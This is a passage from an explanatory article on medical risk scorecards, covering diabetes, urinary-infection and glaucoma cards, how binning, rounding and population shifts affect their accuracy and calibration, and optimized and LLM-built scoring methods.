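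The researchers shortened the list by training a series of models on blood tests, age and sex, starting with 20 tests and removing the least important one each time. They stopped at four tests: HbA1c, triglycerides (a blood fat), HDL cholesterol and gamma-glutamyl transferase (a liver enzyme). Age and sex stayed on the card but hardly affected the result, probably because the blood tests already reflect most of the information they would add.

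An earlier version of the scorecard had a fifth test, the count of reticulocytes (young red blood cells), which was the second-best predictor. But the researchers found this test for only 83 of 17,132 patients in Israeli health records, so they dropped it and lost almost no accuracy. A clinical scorecard is only useful if doctors already order the tests on it, whereas a lender can usually get the same credit report for every applicant.

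The body-measurement card has eight items: age, sex, weight, height, waist, hips, body mass index (weight divided by the square of height) and waist-to-hip ratio. People who fill in the card by hand have to calculate the last two from the others. Edlitz and Segal left out family history because it improved the predictions only slightly.

### Bins and risk bands

The researchers converted each feature to WoE bins and fitted a logistic regression, as credit analysts do. They gave the more important features more bins and required the WoE to move in one direction from bin to bin. A higher total means higher risk, unlike on the HELOC card. The card also has an item for how many years ahead the forecast covers.

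To turn the totals into bands, Edlitz and Segal used bootstrapping, a way of estimating how much a result depends on chance. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, so some people appear twice and others not at all, and then recalculates the result. After many draws, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the original figure is. The researchers drew 1,000 samples from the validation data, compared the diabetes rates that various boundaries would produce, and chose boundaries that separated the groups well. They then measured the risk in each band on the test group:

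| Card | Total points | Risk of diabetes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four blood tests | 1–104 | 0.5% | 0.4–0.7% |
| | 105–116 | 3% | 2–4% |
| | 117–146 | 10% | 8–12% |
| | 147–162 | 23% | 10–37% |
| Body measurements | 1–69 | 1% | 0.8–1% |
| | 70–78 | 5% | 3–6% |
| | 79–96 | 9% | 7–12% |

The interval for the highest band is very wide, roughly what a group of about 40 people would give if nine of them developed diabetes, so the band probably contained only a few dozen of the 8,960 people in the test group. The interval's lower end is 10%, the same as the estimate for the band below, so the data do not firmly establish that patients with 150 points are at higher risk than patients with 140. A doctor who tells a patient with 150 points that the risk is 23% is giving a much more precise figure than the study supports.

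The bands also make the printed risk jump from 3% at 116 points to 10% at 117, although one point can't represent a difference that large. The researchers chose the boundaries to separate levels of risk, without weighing the harm of a missed case against that of a false alarm.

### Comparison with older scores

Doctors already had paper scores for diabetes risk. The best known is the Finnish Diabetes Risk Score (FINDRISC), and the German Diabetes Risk Score (GDRS) is similar but includes more questions about diet. In the table of main results, FINDRISC has an AUC of 0.73 and GDRS 0.66, compared with 0.81 for the body-measurement card and 0.87 for the blood-test card. (The paper's abstract has the Finnish and German figures the wrong way round.)

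The comparison probably overstates the new cards' advantage. Edlitz and Segal describe the older models as trained on the same data as their own, but for FINDRISC they kept the Finnish points and only refitted the step that converts a total into a probability, which cannot change how people are ranked. Biobank also lacked some of the family history that FINDRISC uses. The German score was at a greater disadvantage, because the listed inputs for the rebuilt version omit age and waist circumference, which the original includes. Its AUC was 0.58 in the first draft, which a referee doubted because earlier studies had reported about 0.75 for both scores. The researchers then found an error in their analysis, and the figure rose to 0.66. The body-measurement card would still be ahead of a score with an AUC of 0.75, but by less.

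### Accuracy lost through binning

The loan studies in the previous section found that binning reduced AUC very little. On the blood-test card, the effect on average precision was much larger:

| Model | AUC | Average precision (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Four blood tests, regression | 0.88 | 0.24 (0.17–0.31) |
| Four blood tests, card | 0.87 | 0.13 (0.10–0.17) |
| Body measurements, regression | 0.81 | 0.09 (0.06–0.13) |
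| Body measurements, card | 0.81 | 0.07 (0.05–0.10) |

The regression used the exact test values, and the card used bins and whole points. An invented example shows how the two measures can diverge. Suppose a model sorts 10,000 people, 200 of whom will develop diabetes, into four groups:

| Group | People | Will develop diabetes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| High | 400 | 50 | 12.5% |
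| Middle | 2,500 | 80 | 3.2% |
| Low | 7,000 | 20 | 0.3% |

This model has an AUC of 0.864 and an average precision of 0.20. Suppose a card with coarser bins gives the first two groups the same total score. They then form a single top group of 500 people, 100 of whom will develop diabetes, and a doctor cannot tell the people with a 50% risk from those with a 12.5% risk. The AUC falls only to 0.860, but the average precision falls to 0.13.

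The AUC in this example is based on 1.96 million pairs of people, each made up of one person who will develop diabetes and one who will not. The merger affects only the 40,000 pairs (2%) in which both people are in the top 500. Most of the other pairs compare someone at high risk with someone at low risk, and the card still ranks them correctly. Average precision falls more because it depends mostly on the top of the list, which is where the merger removed the ranking. If a clinic had 100 places on a prevention course and used the finer model to fill them, 50 of the people chosen would be ones who would otherwise develop diabetes. With the card, the clinic would have to pick 100 of the 500 tied people at random, and would reach about 20.

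Something similar probably happened to the diabetes card. HbA1c is by far its strongest item, and risk rises steeply as the value approaches 6.5%, so any bin near the top combines people with quite different risks. The boosted-tree model with HbA1c alone had an average precision of 0.17, compared with 0.13 for the whole card, although their intervals overlap. A doctor looking for the few people at highest risk might therefore do as well with the exact HbA1c value as with the card's total points.

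Edlitz and Segal also report a measure on which the card did better than the regression. With the card, the diabetes rate in the top decile by score was 48 times the rate in the fifth decile. With the regression, it was 33 times. But each decile of the test group has only about 900 people, and very few in the fifth developed diabetes, so one or two cases can change the ratio a lot. The intervals are about 12 to 109 for the card and 11 to 110 for the regression. Edlitz and Segal originally compared the top and bottom deciles, but changed this after a referee objected that such a ratio could make a useless model look impressive.

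Binning can also make a card worse at ranking people by risk. *A gender specific risk assessment of coronary heart disease* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) presents two Chinese scorecards, one for men and one for women, that use WoE bins for ten items from routine check-ups. On data from the development stage, the men's card had an AUC of 0.867, and an ordinary regression on the same ten items had 0.863. On a separate set of about 96,000 people, the regression stayed at 0.862 but the card fell to 0.824. The women's card fell from 0.888 to 0.852, while the regression stayed at 0.883. Because the regressions barely changed between the two sets of data, the cut points had probably been fitted too closely to the first, though Yang and colleagues consider the loss small and the binning reasonable.

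### The argument over categories

Many statisticians think researchers should not cut continuous measurements into categories at all, mainly because doing so throws away information. Such categories are also biologically implausible, since nobody's risk jumps on the day their HbA1c passes a cut point.

Collins, Ogundimu and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the impact of different approaches for handling continuous predictors*, measured what categories cost. They built models of the ten-year risk of hip fracture from the records of women at English general practices, using age, body mass index and a few other items. They then tested the models on 61,563 women in Scotland. For each way of handling the continuous variables, they repeated the process on 200 random samples. The c-index is a version of the AUC for outcomes that occur over time. With 2,000 fractures in each sample, its average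 on the Scottish data was:

| Treatment of continuous variables | c-index |
|---|---|
| Kept continuous, with a straight-line effect | 0.888 |
| Age in five-year bands | 0.885 |
| Five equal-sized groups | 0.875 |
| Three equal-sized groups | 0.839 |
| Two groups, split at the median | 0.786 |
| Two groups, split at the "optimal" cut point | 0.772 |

Splitting age at the median does the most obvious harm, because a woman of 60 and a woman of 90 then get the same risk from their age. The "optimal" split, which an algorithm chose to separate the two groups as sharply as possible, was even worse. It was also the most misleading in small samples. With only 25 fractures, its c-index was 0.857 on the women used to build the model but 0.763 on the Scottish women. Scorecard programs search for cut points in a similar way, so a card built from a small hospital's records could have the same problem.

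Collins and colleagues conclude that researchers should not categorise continuous predictors when they develop prognostic models. Their results support this strongly for two or three groups but much less for fine bins, since five-year age bands lowered the c-index by only 0.003. They also formed equal-sized groups without using the outcome, whereas a scorecard developer can add cut points where the risk changes fastest. But the c-index, like the AUC, can stay high while a model gets worse at the high-risk end, so the 0.003 drop may understate the loss from fine bins.

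Researchers still categorise continuous predictors very often. According to *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression*, an earlier review of type 2 diabetes models found that 63% of studies had categorised some or all of them. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* gives some of the reasons. Analysts don't have to assume that risk follows a particular curve, and the results seem easier to interpret and report. But the results can change with the number and position of the cut points, and two groups can't reveal a curved relationship, such as a risk that is high at both extremes of weight.

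Edlitz and Segal defend their cards as accessible. They cite an estimate that 84% of people with undiagnosed diabetes live in low- and middle-income countries, where laboratories and computers can be hard to reach. A paper card costs almost nothing and needs no electricity, and a patient can fill it in at home.

This is a good argument for the body-measurement card, which lost little accuracy, but a weaker one for the blood-test card, which lost far more. The blood-test card requires a laboratory to measure four substances, and that laboratory can usually also run the regression's short formula and print the risk with the results. The regression uses the same inputs as the card, so the patient would need no further tests. A doctor might still want the points table to see which results raised the risk, but could have it alongside the more accurate figure.

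Other researchers have since used the same method in hospitals, where speed matters more than access. A scorecard by Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An Easy and Quick Risk-Stratified Early Forewarning Model for Septic Shock*, uses only vital signs and a quick blood gas test to warn of septic shock, a life-threatening complication of infection. Its AUC was 0.946, against 0.965 for the best complex model, and the rate of shock in its four risk bands ranged from 0.3% to 88.6%.

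### A different population

At a referee's request, Edlitz and Segal tested the blood-test card on the records of Clalit, Israel's largest healthcare organisation. They selected patients aged 40 to 70 who had visited its clinics between 2006 and 2011, had at least three HbA1c tests, and did not have diabetes at the start. They counted a patient as having developed diabetes after a doctor's diagnosis or two consecutive HbA1c results of 6.5% or more. Of the 17,132 patients, 4.1% developed it, more than twice the rate in the Biobank group. The card's AUC was 0.75, down from 0.87 in the Biobank group.

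The card's average precision at Clalit was 0.11, less than three times the 0.041 expected from a random ranking. In the Biobank test, it was 0.13, about seven times the 0.018 expected from a random ranking of that group.

Part of the explanation is the mix of patients. Doctors tend to order repeated HbA1c tests for people they already suspect are at risk. At Clalit, 41% of the patients had prediabetes, an HbA1c from 5.7% to just under 6.5%, compared with 11% of the Biobank test group. Prediabetes was also less informative there:

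| Group | Biobank: developed diabetes | Clalit: developed diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal HbA1c | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Prediabetes | 9.4% | 7.1% |

In the Biobank group, people with prediabetes were about twelve times as likely to develop diabetes as people with a normal HbA1c, compared with three and a half times at Clalit. This difference matters for the blood-test card because it depends on HbA1c. Within each HbA1c group in the Biobank data, the blood-test and body-measurement cards had the same AUC, 0.81 among people with normal values and 0.73 among people with prediabetes. At Clalit, the blood-test card's AUC was 0.69 among people with normal values and 0.68 among people with prediabetes. Edlitz and Segal could not test the body-measurement card, FINDRISC or GDRS there because the records lacked waist measurements and other inputs.

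They consider the Clalit result a validation of the card's general applicability, though a weaker one than they had in Britain. It supports the claim that the card ranks patients better than chance in another country, but not the risks printed for the bands, because the only results they report for Clalit, AUC and average precision, do not test calibration.

The printed risks depend on the base rate, the share of the whole population that develops the disease. The odds of developing diabetes were 0.018 in the Biobank group and 0.043 at Clalit, about 2.35 times higher. If everything else were the same, the odds in every band would also be 2.35 times higher:

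| Points | Printed risk | Risk at Clalit's base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–104 | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 105–116 | 3% | 7% |
| 117–146 | 10% | 21% |
| 147–162 | 23% | 41% |

A doctor at Clalit who relied on the printed figures would tell many patients that their risk was half what it really was. Credit analysts correct this kind of error by changing the base score. This works if test results have the same distribution as before, both among people who develop diabetes and among those who don't. That wasn't the case at Clalit, where patients with prediabetes had a lower risk than those in the Biobank group and patients with normal values had a higher one. Raising the risk in every band would therefore probably overcorrect at the top of the card. Edlitz and Segal say that the weights themselves may need adjusting for other populations.

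The risks may also be too low for ordinary British patients. People who volunteer for health research tend to be healthier than average, and 4.8% of all Biobank participants had diabetes at the start, compared with about 6% of the British population. The paper also compares the 1.79% in the study with a national figure of 6.3%, but this exaggerates the problem, because the first figure is the share of people who developed diabetes over seven years and the second is the share who have it.

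Small decisions about the data can also change the printed risks. A July 2021 draft of the study, *Prediction of type 2 diabetes mellitus onset using logistic regression-based scoreboards*, gave risks of 0.9%, 8%, 18% and 38% for the four bands, compared with 0.5%, 3%, 10% and 23% in the published version. The draft's card included the fifth blood test and had slightly different band boundaries, which explains some of the change. But the draft also counted about 970 new cases among 44,873 people, while the final paper counted about 800 among 44,709. Removing 164 people lowered the number of cases by about 170, so nearly everyone removed must have been counted as a new case. The final paper also excluded people diagnosed with diabetes before their first visit, so most of those removed probably already had diabetes by then.

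A clinic could check the printed risks by recording its patients' totals and counting how many in each band develop diabetes. Because the card forecasts risk over about seven years, the check would take about that long. It would also need good records, which the clinics that most need a paper card are the least likely to have.

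## Two point systems for the same hospital admissions

The makers of many medical scores skip the weight of evidence and round the coefficients of a logistic regression to whole numbers. In *Risk score models for urinary tract infection hospitalization*, Alizadeh, Vahdat and colleagues (2024) built one scorecard this way and another by the credit-scoring method, using the same records for the same purpose.

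The records are bills to Medicare, the US public health insurer for people over 65. Both cards predict whether a patient will be admitted to hospital with a urinary tract infection in the following month. Doctors can often treat these infections without a hospital stay, so health officials count the admissions as potentially preventable. American hospitals had about 380,600 such admissions in 2017, which cost $2.55 billion. An insurer that knew who was at risk could phone those patients or offer them preventive care.

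Alizadeh and colleagues took a random 5% sample of Medicare patients and kept those who had previously been diagnosed with a urinary infection and did not live in a nursing home. Each record describes one patient in one month with 821 variables, including diagnoses, spending and the quality of the last hospital the patient used. The researchers built the cards on 64,673 patients from 2011 and tested them on 60,574 from 2012. Many people probably appear in both years, so the test shows whether the cards still work a year later, not whether they work for new patients. An admission followed in only 0.71% of the records.

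### The rounded regression

For the first card, the researchers divided every variable into categories and made each category a separate yes-or-no item. They fitted a logistic regression with a LASSO penalty, which shrinks the coefficients and sets the weakest to zero, leaving at most ten items. They then divided the coefficients by 0.83 and rounded the results. This divisor comes from halving a starting value until the card's totals span a range the developer has chosen.

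Suppose a woman of 82 has dementia and had a urinary infection last year. Four months ago she spent a week in hospital with heart failure, at a cost of $12,000, and her doctors' bills since then come to $2,000. The rounded card scores her as follows:

| Item | Points | Invented patient |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia, delirium or another cognitive disorder | 1 | 1 |
| Coronary care unit in the last three months | 2 | 0 |
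| Intensive care unit in the last three months | 2 | 0 |
| No other illnesses recorded in hospital claims | −3 | 0 |
| No other illnesses recorded in nursing-facility claims | −1 | −1 |
| Under $30 of hospital and nursing-facility costs in six months | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | −4 to 6 | 0 |

Each point multiplies the odds of admission by e^0.83, or 2.3. Any coefficient between 0.42 and 1.24 rounds to one point, so an item that raises the odds by half counts the same as one that more than triples them. Items with weaker effects round to zero and are left off the scorecard.

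### The scorecard

For the second card, an algorithm cut each variable into bins so that the WoE rose or fell steadily from one bin to the next. The researchers kept the 15 variables with the highest information value, and a LASSO regression on the WoEs reduced them to ten. They scaled the points so that every 10 additional points double the odds of admission. They added no base score, so a total of zero corresponds roughly to the average risk, 0.7% a month.

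| Item | Points | Invented patient |
|---|---|---|
| Age | under 65: −5; 65–69: −4; 70–74: −3; 75–79: −1; 80–84: 0; 85 or over: 2 | 0 |
| Index of other illnesses, from hospital claims | 0: −29; 1–2: −2; 3: −1; 4–6: 2; 7 or more: 3 | 2 |
| The same index, from nursing-facility claims | 0: −2; 1: 1; 2: 2; 3–4: 3; 5–7: 4; 8 or more: 7 | −2 |
| Doctors' bills in the last six months | under $30: 6; to $600: 3; to $1,200: 2; to $1,300: 0; above: −2 | −2 |
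| Inpatient and outpatient costs in the last six months | under $30: 7; to $1,800: 4; to $3,600: −1; to $82,500: −3; to $187,900: −10; above: −18 | −3 |
| Cognitive disorder | no: −3; yes: 4 | 4 |
| Urinary infection more than six months ago | no: −2; yes: 1 | 1 |
| Bacterial infection more than six months ago | no: −1; yes: 4 | −1 |
| Readmission rate of the last hospital | under 12.9%: −3; to 14.7%: 0; to 17.5%: 1; above: 6 | 1 |
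| Intensive care in the last three months | no: −1; yes: 21 | −1 |
| **Total** | | −1 |

The patient's index of other illnesses is 4, and 15% of patients at her hospital return within 30 days. Her total of −1 puts her odds of admission about 7% below average.

Alizadeh and colleagues give the card's range as −65 to 40, but the points in their table add up to between −66 and 61. The difference matches the points for the intensive care item, which they seem to have left out of the sum. That item can add more points than any other on the card, so a patient who has just left intensive care could score above the stated maximum.

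### What a 32-point gap means

The index of other illnesses from hospital claims has the widest range of points, from −29 to 3. On the scale Alizadeh and colleagues use, every 10 points double the odds, so this 32-point difference means that the odds of admission are about nine times higher (2^3.2 ≈ 9.2) for the sickest group than for patients with no recorded illnesses. Alizadeh and colleagues report them as three times higher.

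They probably mistook the number of doublings for the factor itself. The sentence appears in both the published article and the draft they posted in 2023.

The rounded card supports the larger figure. It deducts three points from patients with no illnesses in their hospital claims, which changes the odds by a factor of 12. Rounding makes that figure uncertain, but even the smallest coefficient that rounds to three points would give a factor of about eight.

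A doctor using the card could easily make the same mistake, because adding points multiplies the odds. Printing the risk beside each total, as the diabetes cards do for each band, would spare readers the calculation. Alizadeh and colleagues print neither the risks nor the regression intercepts needed to calculate them exactly.

### Accuracy and the choice of threshold

The scorecard ranked patients best, with an AUC of 0.688, compared with 0.670 for the rounded card and 0.663 for the plain regression. Rounding did no harm here, unlike the binning of the diabetes blood tests, though the differences are small and the article gives no confidence intervals. All three models are weak. They use Medicare's bills, which contain no laboratory results or vital signs. An earlier model on similar data had an AUC of 0.63, or 0.72 with a separate model for each cluster of patients.

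To turn the totals into a yes or no, the researchers chose the threshold with the highest F10 score on the training data. The F10 score counts a missed admission 100 times as heavily as a false alarm:

F10 = 101 × caught / (101 × caught + 100 × missed + false alarms)

The thresholds are in an appendix to the draft, *Risk Score Models for Unplanned Urinary Tract Infection Hospitalization* (2023). The rounded card flags everyone above −1, and the scorecard flags everyone above −6. Both flag the woman with dementia, although the scorecard puts her risk slightly below average.

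That happens to many patients. The plain regression caught 92% of admissions, the rounded card 90% and the scorecard 86%, but only about 1% of the people they flagged went into hospital. The published figures imply roughly these results for every 10,000 monthly records, 71 of which precede an admission:

| Rule | People flagged | Admissions caught | F10 | False alarms + 100 × missed admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
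| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7,100 |
| Flag everybody | 10,000 | 71 | 0.42 | 9,900 |
| Plain regression | 7,300 | 65 | 0.457 | 7,800 |
| Rounded card | 6,800 | 64 | 0.467 | 7,400 |
| Scorecard | 6,000 | 61 | 0.467 | 7,000 |

Flagging every admission would give an F10 of 0.42, so values of 0.467 are only a small improvement. The last column counts each missed case as equal to 100 false alarms. On this measure, the scorecard is barely better than doing nothing, and the rounded card is worse. Maximizing F10 leads to such a low threshold because F10 also gives credit for each case caught. At the threshold with the highest F10, catching one more case makes up for more than 200 extra false alarms.

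Alizadeh and colleagues justify the weight by arguing that reviewing a case costs much less than a hospital stay. The average stay costs about $6,700, according to the national figures. The scorecard flags about 100 people for each admission it catches, so a review could cost at most $67 per person to break even, even if reviews prevented every admission the scorecard caught. A phone call might be cheap enough, but a home visit probably would not.

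An insurer with a fixed number of calls to make can start with the highest totals and work down, without setting a threshold. The researchers simulated this and found that calling by either card's totals reached clearly more of the future admissions than calling people at random.

### Points for low spending

Both cards give points to patients who have cost Medicare little. On the scorecard, someone with less than $30 in doctors' bills and less than $30 in hospital costs over six months gains 13 points, while someone in the most expensive category for both loses 20. All else equal, the first patient's odds of admission are almost ten times the second's.

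These items can decide who is flagged. In the draft's appendix, two example patients scored on the rounded card are identical except that one had cost less than $30. That patient scores 0, which is above the threshold, and the other scores −1, which is not. The appendix also gives scorecard totals for two patients who differ only in age and spending. The patient with lower spending scores 1, despite being younger, and the other scores −12.

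Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that doctors monitor expensive patients more closely and manage their illnesses better. They cite a study in rural China in which high-cost patients with more outpatient visits had fewer preventable admissions. This may be right, but the cards don't test it, and at least two other explanations are possible.

One is overlap between the items. A patient with no hospital claims usually has low hospital costs and no illnesses recorded in hospital claims, so the scorecard adds 7 points for the costs and deducts 29 for the missing illnesses. Low spenders as a group may therefore have a low risk, even though the card gives them points for low spending. When two variables overlap this much, a regression can give one of them the opposite sign from the one it would have alone, so credit analysts check the sign of every weight. The article doesn't report how many patients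 in each spending category went into hospital, so a reader can't check whether low spenders had a low risk.

The other explanation is how the researchers selected patients. They excluded anyone whose care cost less than $2,000 over the year. The article doesn't specify whether that total included months after the prediction. If it did, the rule would have removed many low spenders who stayed well and kept those who fell ill, so low spending would look dangerous even if it had no effect. Suppose two women each cost Medicare $500 between January and June. One stays healthy and costs little for the rest of the year, so the rule removes her. The other goes into hospital with a urinary infection in July, and the bill takes her total above $2,000, so she stays in the data.

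The points correctly show how the model calculates its total, but not why people fall ill. Higher medical bills, for example, don't protect a patient. A reader may still conclude that they do, because a points table lists spending in the same way as age and dementia and doesn't mark which items are causes. An insurer that made this mistake might decide that its expensive patients needed less attention.

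### Choosing whole-number points directly

Computer scientists have looked for alternatives to rounding for more than a decade. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a regression whose coefficients are 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding turns them into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The strongest item then gets the same score as each of the next two, and three items drop out. Dividing by 0.83 first, as on the urinary infection card, gives 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. There are infinitely many possible divisors, and each can produce a different card. The LASSO penalty also distorts the coefficients before rounding.

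Experts have sometimes avoided the problem by choosing the points themselves. A panel did this for CHADS2, a widely used score for the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older each add one point, and an earlier stroke adds two. Stroke risk rises from 1.9% at zero points to 18.2% at six.

Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, used a different method, RiskSLIM, which considers only cards with small whole-number points. It minimises the same measure of error as ordinary logistic regression, plus a small penalty for each item on the card. It can rule out large groups of possible cards at once, and when it finishes, it produces a proof that no other card within the developer's limits does better on the training data. If a five-item card performs badly, the developer then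 knows that the cause is overly tight limits rather than rounding. Ustun and Rudin also warn that rounding and rescaling can damage a card's calibration in ways that are hard to repair. They worked with Massachusetts General Hospital on a RiskSLIM card for predicting seizures in intensive care. The method's main weakness is speed, because search time can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

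AutoScore, from 2020, follows a fixed sequence of steps and offers no such proof. It ranks the variables with a random forest, divides the numeric ones into bins and assigns whole-number points, up to a total of 100.

FasterRisk searches for good cards without proving that they are the best. It first builds a regression one item at a time, keeping the ten most promising versions at each step and every coefficient between −5 and 5. It then looks for other sets of items that fit almost as well. For each set, it tries about 20 multipliers and rounds the coefficients one at a time, checking the effect on the model's error each time. It usually finishes within minutes and gives the developer several cards to choose from.

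Liu and colleagues show two scorecards for judging whether a breast lesion is malignant. Both give 4 points for an irregular shape, 2 for a spiky margin and 3 for an age of 60 or more, and deduct 5 for a sharply defined margin. One also deducts 2 points for an oval shape, while the other adds 1 for an age of 45 or more. Their AUCs on test data were 0.853 and 0.859. Since cards with different items can perform almost equally well, an item's presence on a card is weak evidence that it matters more than the items left off.

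### One-point checklists built by language models

The coarsest cards give one point for each item that applies and flag the patient once the count reaches a threshold. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, published in January 2026, argues that doctors under time pressure are more likely to remember such a list and use it correctly. It describes AgentScore, a system that writes these lists with the help of language models.

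One language model, GPT-5 in the main experiments, proposes rules such as "heart rate divided by mean blood pressure is at least 1.5". It receives variable names and summary statistics but no individual patient records. Ordinary software tests each rule on the data and discards any with an AUC below 0.60 on its own, along with most near-duplicates of earlier rules. A second model rejects rules that make no clinical sense, and a third assembles up to six of the remaining rules into a checklist. The software then measures the checklist's accuracy and sets the threshold. A full run costs about a dollar. A language model working without the data checks produced checklists with an average AUC of only 0.59.

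This is a checklist for predicting death within three years in people with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs. Two points mean high risk:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Lung function at least 15% below the best of the last five years | 1 |
| Lung function at or below 50% of the predicted value | 1 |
| Lung function at or below 30% of the predicted value | 1 |
| At least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home | 1 |

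Each item on the checklist is worth one point, but a patient with lung function of 25% meets both the second and third rules. Very poor lung function therefore earns two points, which is enough on its own to reach the threshold.

The researchers tested AgentScore on eight tasks using US hospital records, such as predicting which heart failure patients would die in hospital. The average AUCs were:

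| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression | 0.72 |
| AutoScore | 0.72 |
| AgentScore | 0.71 |
| FasterRisk, points limited to −1, 0 and 1 | 0.68 |
| RiskSLIM, points limited to −1, 0 and 1 | 0.66 |
| Optimal Checklists, an earlier method for one-point lists | 0.62 |

AgentScore's lists scored only 0.01 lower than logistic regression, which suggests that one point per item can be enough for tasks like these. The comparison with FasterRisk and RiskSLIM is less informative because both were designed to use larger points, and the researchers restricted them to keep all the cards similarly simple. AutoScore, which kept its full range of points, did slightly better than AgentScore.

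Results on data from other places were mixed. A checklist built on British cystic fibrosis patients had an AUC of only 0.60 in Canada, though it beat the referral guidelines for lung transplants. In predicting deaths in intensive care, AgentScore had an AUC of 0.74 at a second hospital, ahead of two established scores but slightly behind Optimal Checklists at 0.76.

The researchers also asked 18 clinicians to compare four AgentScore checklists with FasterRisk cards for the same tasks and to assume both were equally accurate. The clinicians judged the checklists easier to apply at the bedside in 71% of comparisons and preferred to deploy them in 81%. They only looked at the checklists and cards, so the survey doesn't show whether they would make fewer errors or treat patients better with a checklist.

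Some of the clinicians objected to the arithmetic on the FasterRisk cards, mentioning points such as 3 and 5, so the survey seems to have used cards with larger points than the accuracy test allowed. If so, the 0.68 score came from different FasterRisk cards, and nobody measured the accuracy of the ones the clinicians found awkward.

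## A glaucoma card that sorts patients into referral bands

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, often because the pressure inside the eye is too high, and the lost sight does not return. Many patients notice nothing until late in the disease. Often the first person to examine them is an optometrist, who may have no special training in glaucoma but has to decide how soon they should see a specialist. At Johns Hopkins University, Gomez, Wang and colleagues built a scorecard for this decision, described in *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024). Each range of total scores corresponds to a deadline for the referral. The researchers made the card for an experiment with 87 optometrists, who referred patients more accurately with AI advice than without it.

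### Surgery as a measure of urgency

Medical records don't show how urgent a referral should have been, so the researchers used the timing of glaucoma surgery as a substitute. If an eye had surgery within 3 months of the first visit, they counted an urgent referral as the right answer. If the surgery came 3 to 12 months after, the right answer was a referral within that time. If the eye had no surgery within a year, the right answer was not to refer.

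The records come from patients of the university's Wilmer Eye Institute between 2013 and 2021. Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2024) had already used them to train neural networks in *Deep learning-based identification of eyes at risk for glaucoma surgery*. On the first visit, each patient had a visual field test, which measures how well the eye detects faint lights in different directions, and a scan that measures the thickness of the nerve fibres at the back of the eye. The records also include eye pressure, sharpness of vision, age, sex and race. The researchers counted only operations that Wilmer surgeons mostly used for uncontrolled glaucoma, and left out milder procedures that they often combined with cataract surgery.

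An operation has a clear date, whereas visual field results are often unreliable. But Wang, Bradley and colleagues note that the decision to operate also depends on surgeons' preferences, whether the patient refuses, and whether surgery is unusually risky for that patient. Someone who needed an operation but refused it is recorded as not needing a referral. The surgeons could also see the pressure readings and test results that the models use, so the card partly predicts how surgeons at one hospital respond to those numbers.

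All of these patients were already at a specialist centre, and 404 of the 1,477 eyes (27%) in the data for the 3-month window had surgery. Urgent cases are much rarer among the people an optometrist sees. Scimex's *AI could halve unnecessary glaucoma referrals* describes a screening study in which eye doctors referred 118 people, but only 40 people in the whole study had glaucoma, and the doctors missed some of those. A risk estimated at Wilmer would therefore be too high for most optometrists' patients, the opposite of the diabetes card's problem in Israel.

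### Adding up the points

Gomez and colleagues built the card by the credit-scoring method, using a free software package called scorecardpy. Every patient starts with a base score of 470. The researchers' example patient loses points on five items:

470 − 9 − 55 − 19 − 28 − 17 = 342

The total falls into one of three coloured bands:

| Total | Band | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 395 | Red | See a glaucoma specialist within 3 months |
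| 395 to 500 | Yellow | See a glaucoma specialist within 3 to 12 months |
| 500 to 680 | Green | No referral at present |

The patient is in the red band, 53 points below its upper edge. Without the 55-point deduction, the total would be 397, which is in the yellow band. Removing any other single deduction would leave the patient in the red band.

A high total means low risk on this card, as on most loan cards. Even a total of 342, about half the maximum, leads to the most urgent recommendation. The diabetes card works the other way round, so a doctor who used both could easily misread one.

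The base score of 470 is in the yellow band, so a patient whose measurements neither raise nor lower the score would get an appointment within a year. Only patients who gain at least 30 points avoid a referral. The published bands leave out totals of exactly 395 and 500, so a developer would have to assign these to a band.

### The risk behind a total

The card gives no probabilities, and readers can't calculate them without the scale, which Gomez and colleagues don't report. They may have kept the package's defaults, which R Documentation's *Creating a Scorecard* gives as 600 points at odds of 1 to 19, with 50 points to double the odds. That page covers the R package, and scorecardpy is its Python version, according to PyPI's *Credit Risk Scorecard*. Mamidi, Tran-Nguyen and colleagues (2021) used scorecardpy in *Development of An Individualized Risk Prediction Model for COVID-19* and report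 the same three defaults.

If the glaucoma card uses these settings, the calculation is the same as for the HELOC card:

factor = 50 / ln 2 = 72.1

offset = 600 − 72.1 × ln 19 = 387.6

log-odds of surgery = (387.6 − total) / 72.1

The example patient's log-odds of surgery are 45.6/72.1 = 0.63, which gives odds of 1.88 and a risk of 65%. The 55-point deduction multiplies the odds by 2.1, and the 9-point deduction multiplies them by 1.13.

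Other scales give very different risks for the same totals. A similar package called toad has defaults of 750 points at odds of 35 to 1, with 60 points to double the odds. The table also includes the HELOC card's scale:

| Total | scorecardpy defaults | toad defaults | HELOC card's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 (example patient) | 65% | 76% | 83% |
| 395 (edge of red) | 47% | 63% | 43% |
| 470 (base score) | 24% | 42% | 5% |
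| 500 (edge of green) | 17% | 34% | 2% |

The base score is some evidence of which scale is right, since it should roughly match the share of eyes in the data that had surgery. That share was 27% for surgery within 3 months, and adding up the separate groups for the first year gives about 21%. The scorecardpy defaults put the base score at 24%, between the two, and the other scales are far off. This is a rough check, because the intercept of a regression with overlapping variables can differ a good deal from the average log-odds. Gomez and colleagues describe the outcome only as surgery, so it isn't clear whether the 65% would refer to 3 months or a longer period.

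If the defaults apply, the green band covers risks from 17% down to about 2%. Patients with totals of 501 and 679 would get the same advice, although the first would have roughly ten times the risk of the second.

### The same defaults on a COVID-19 card

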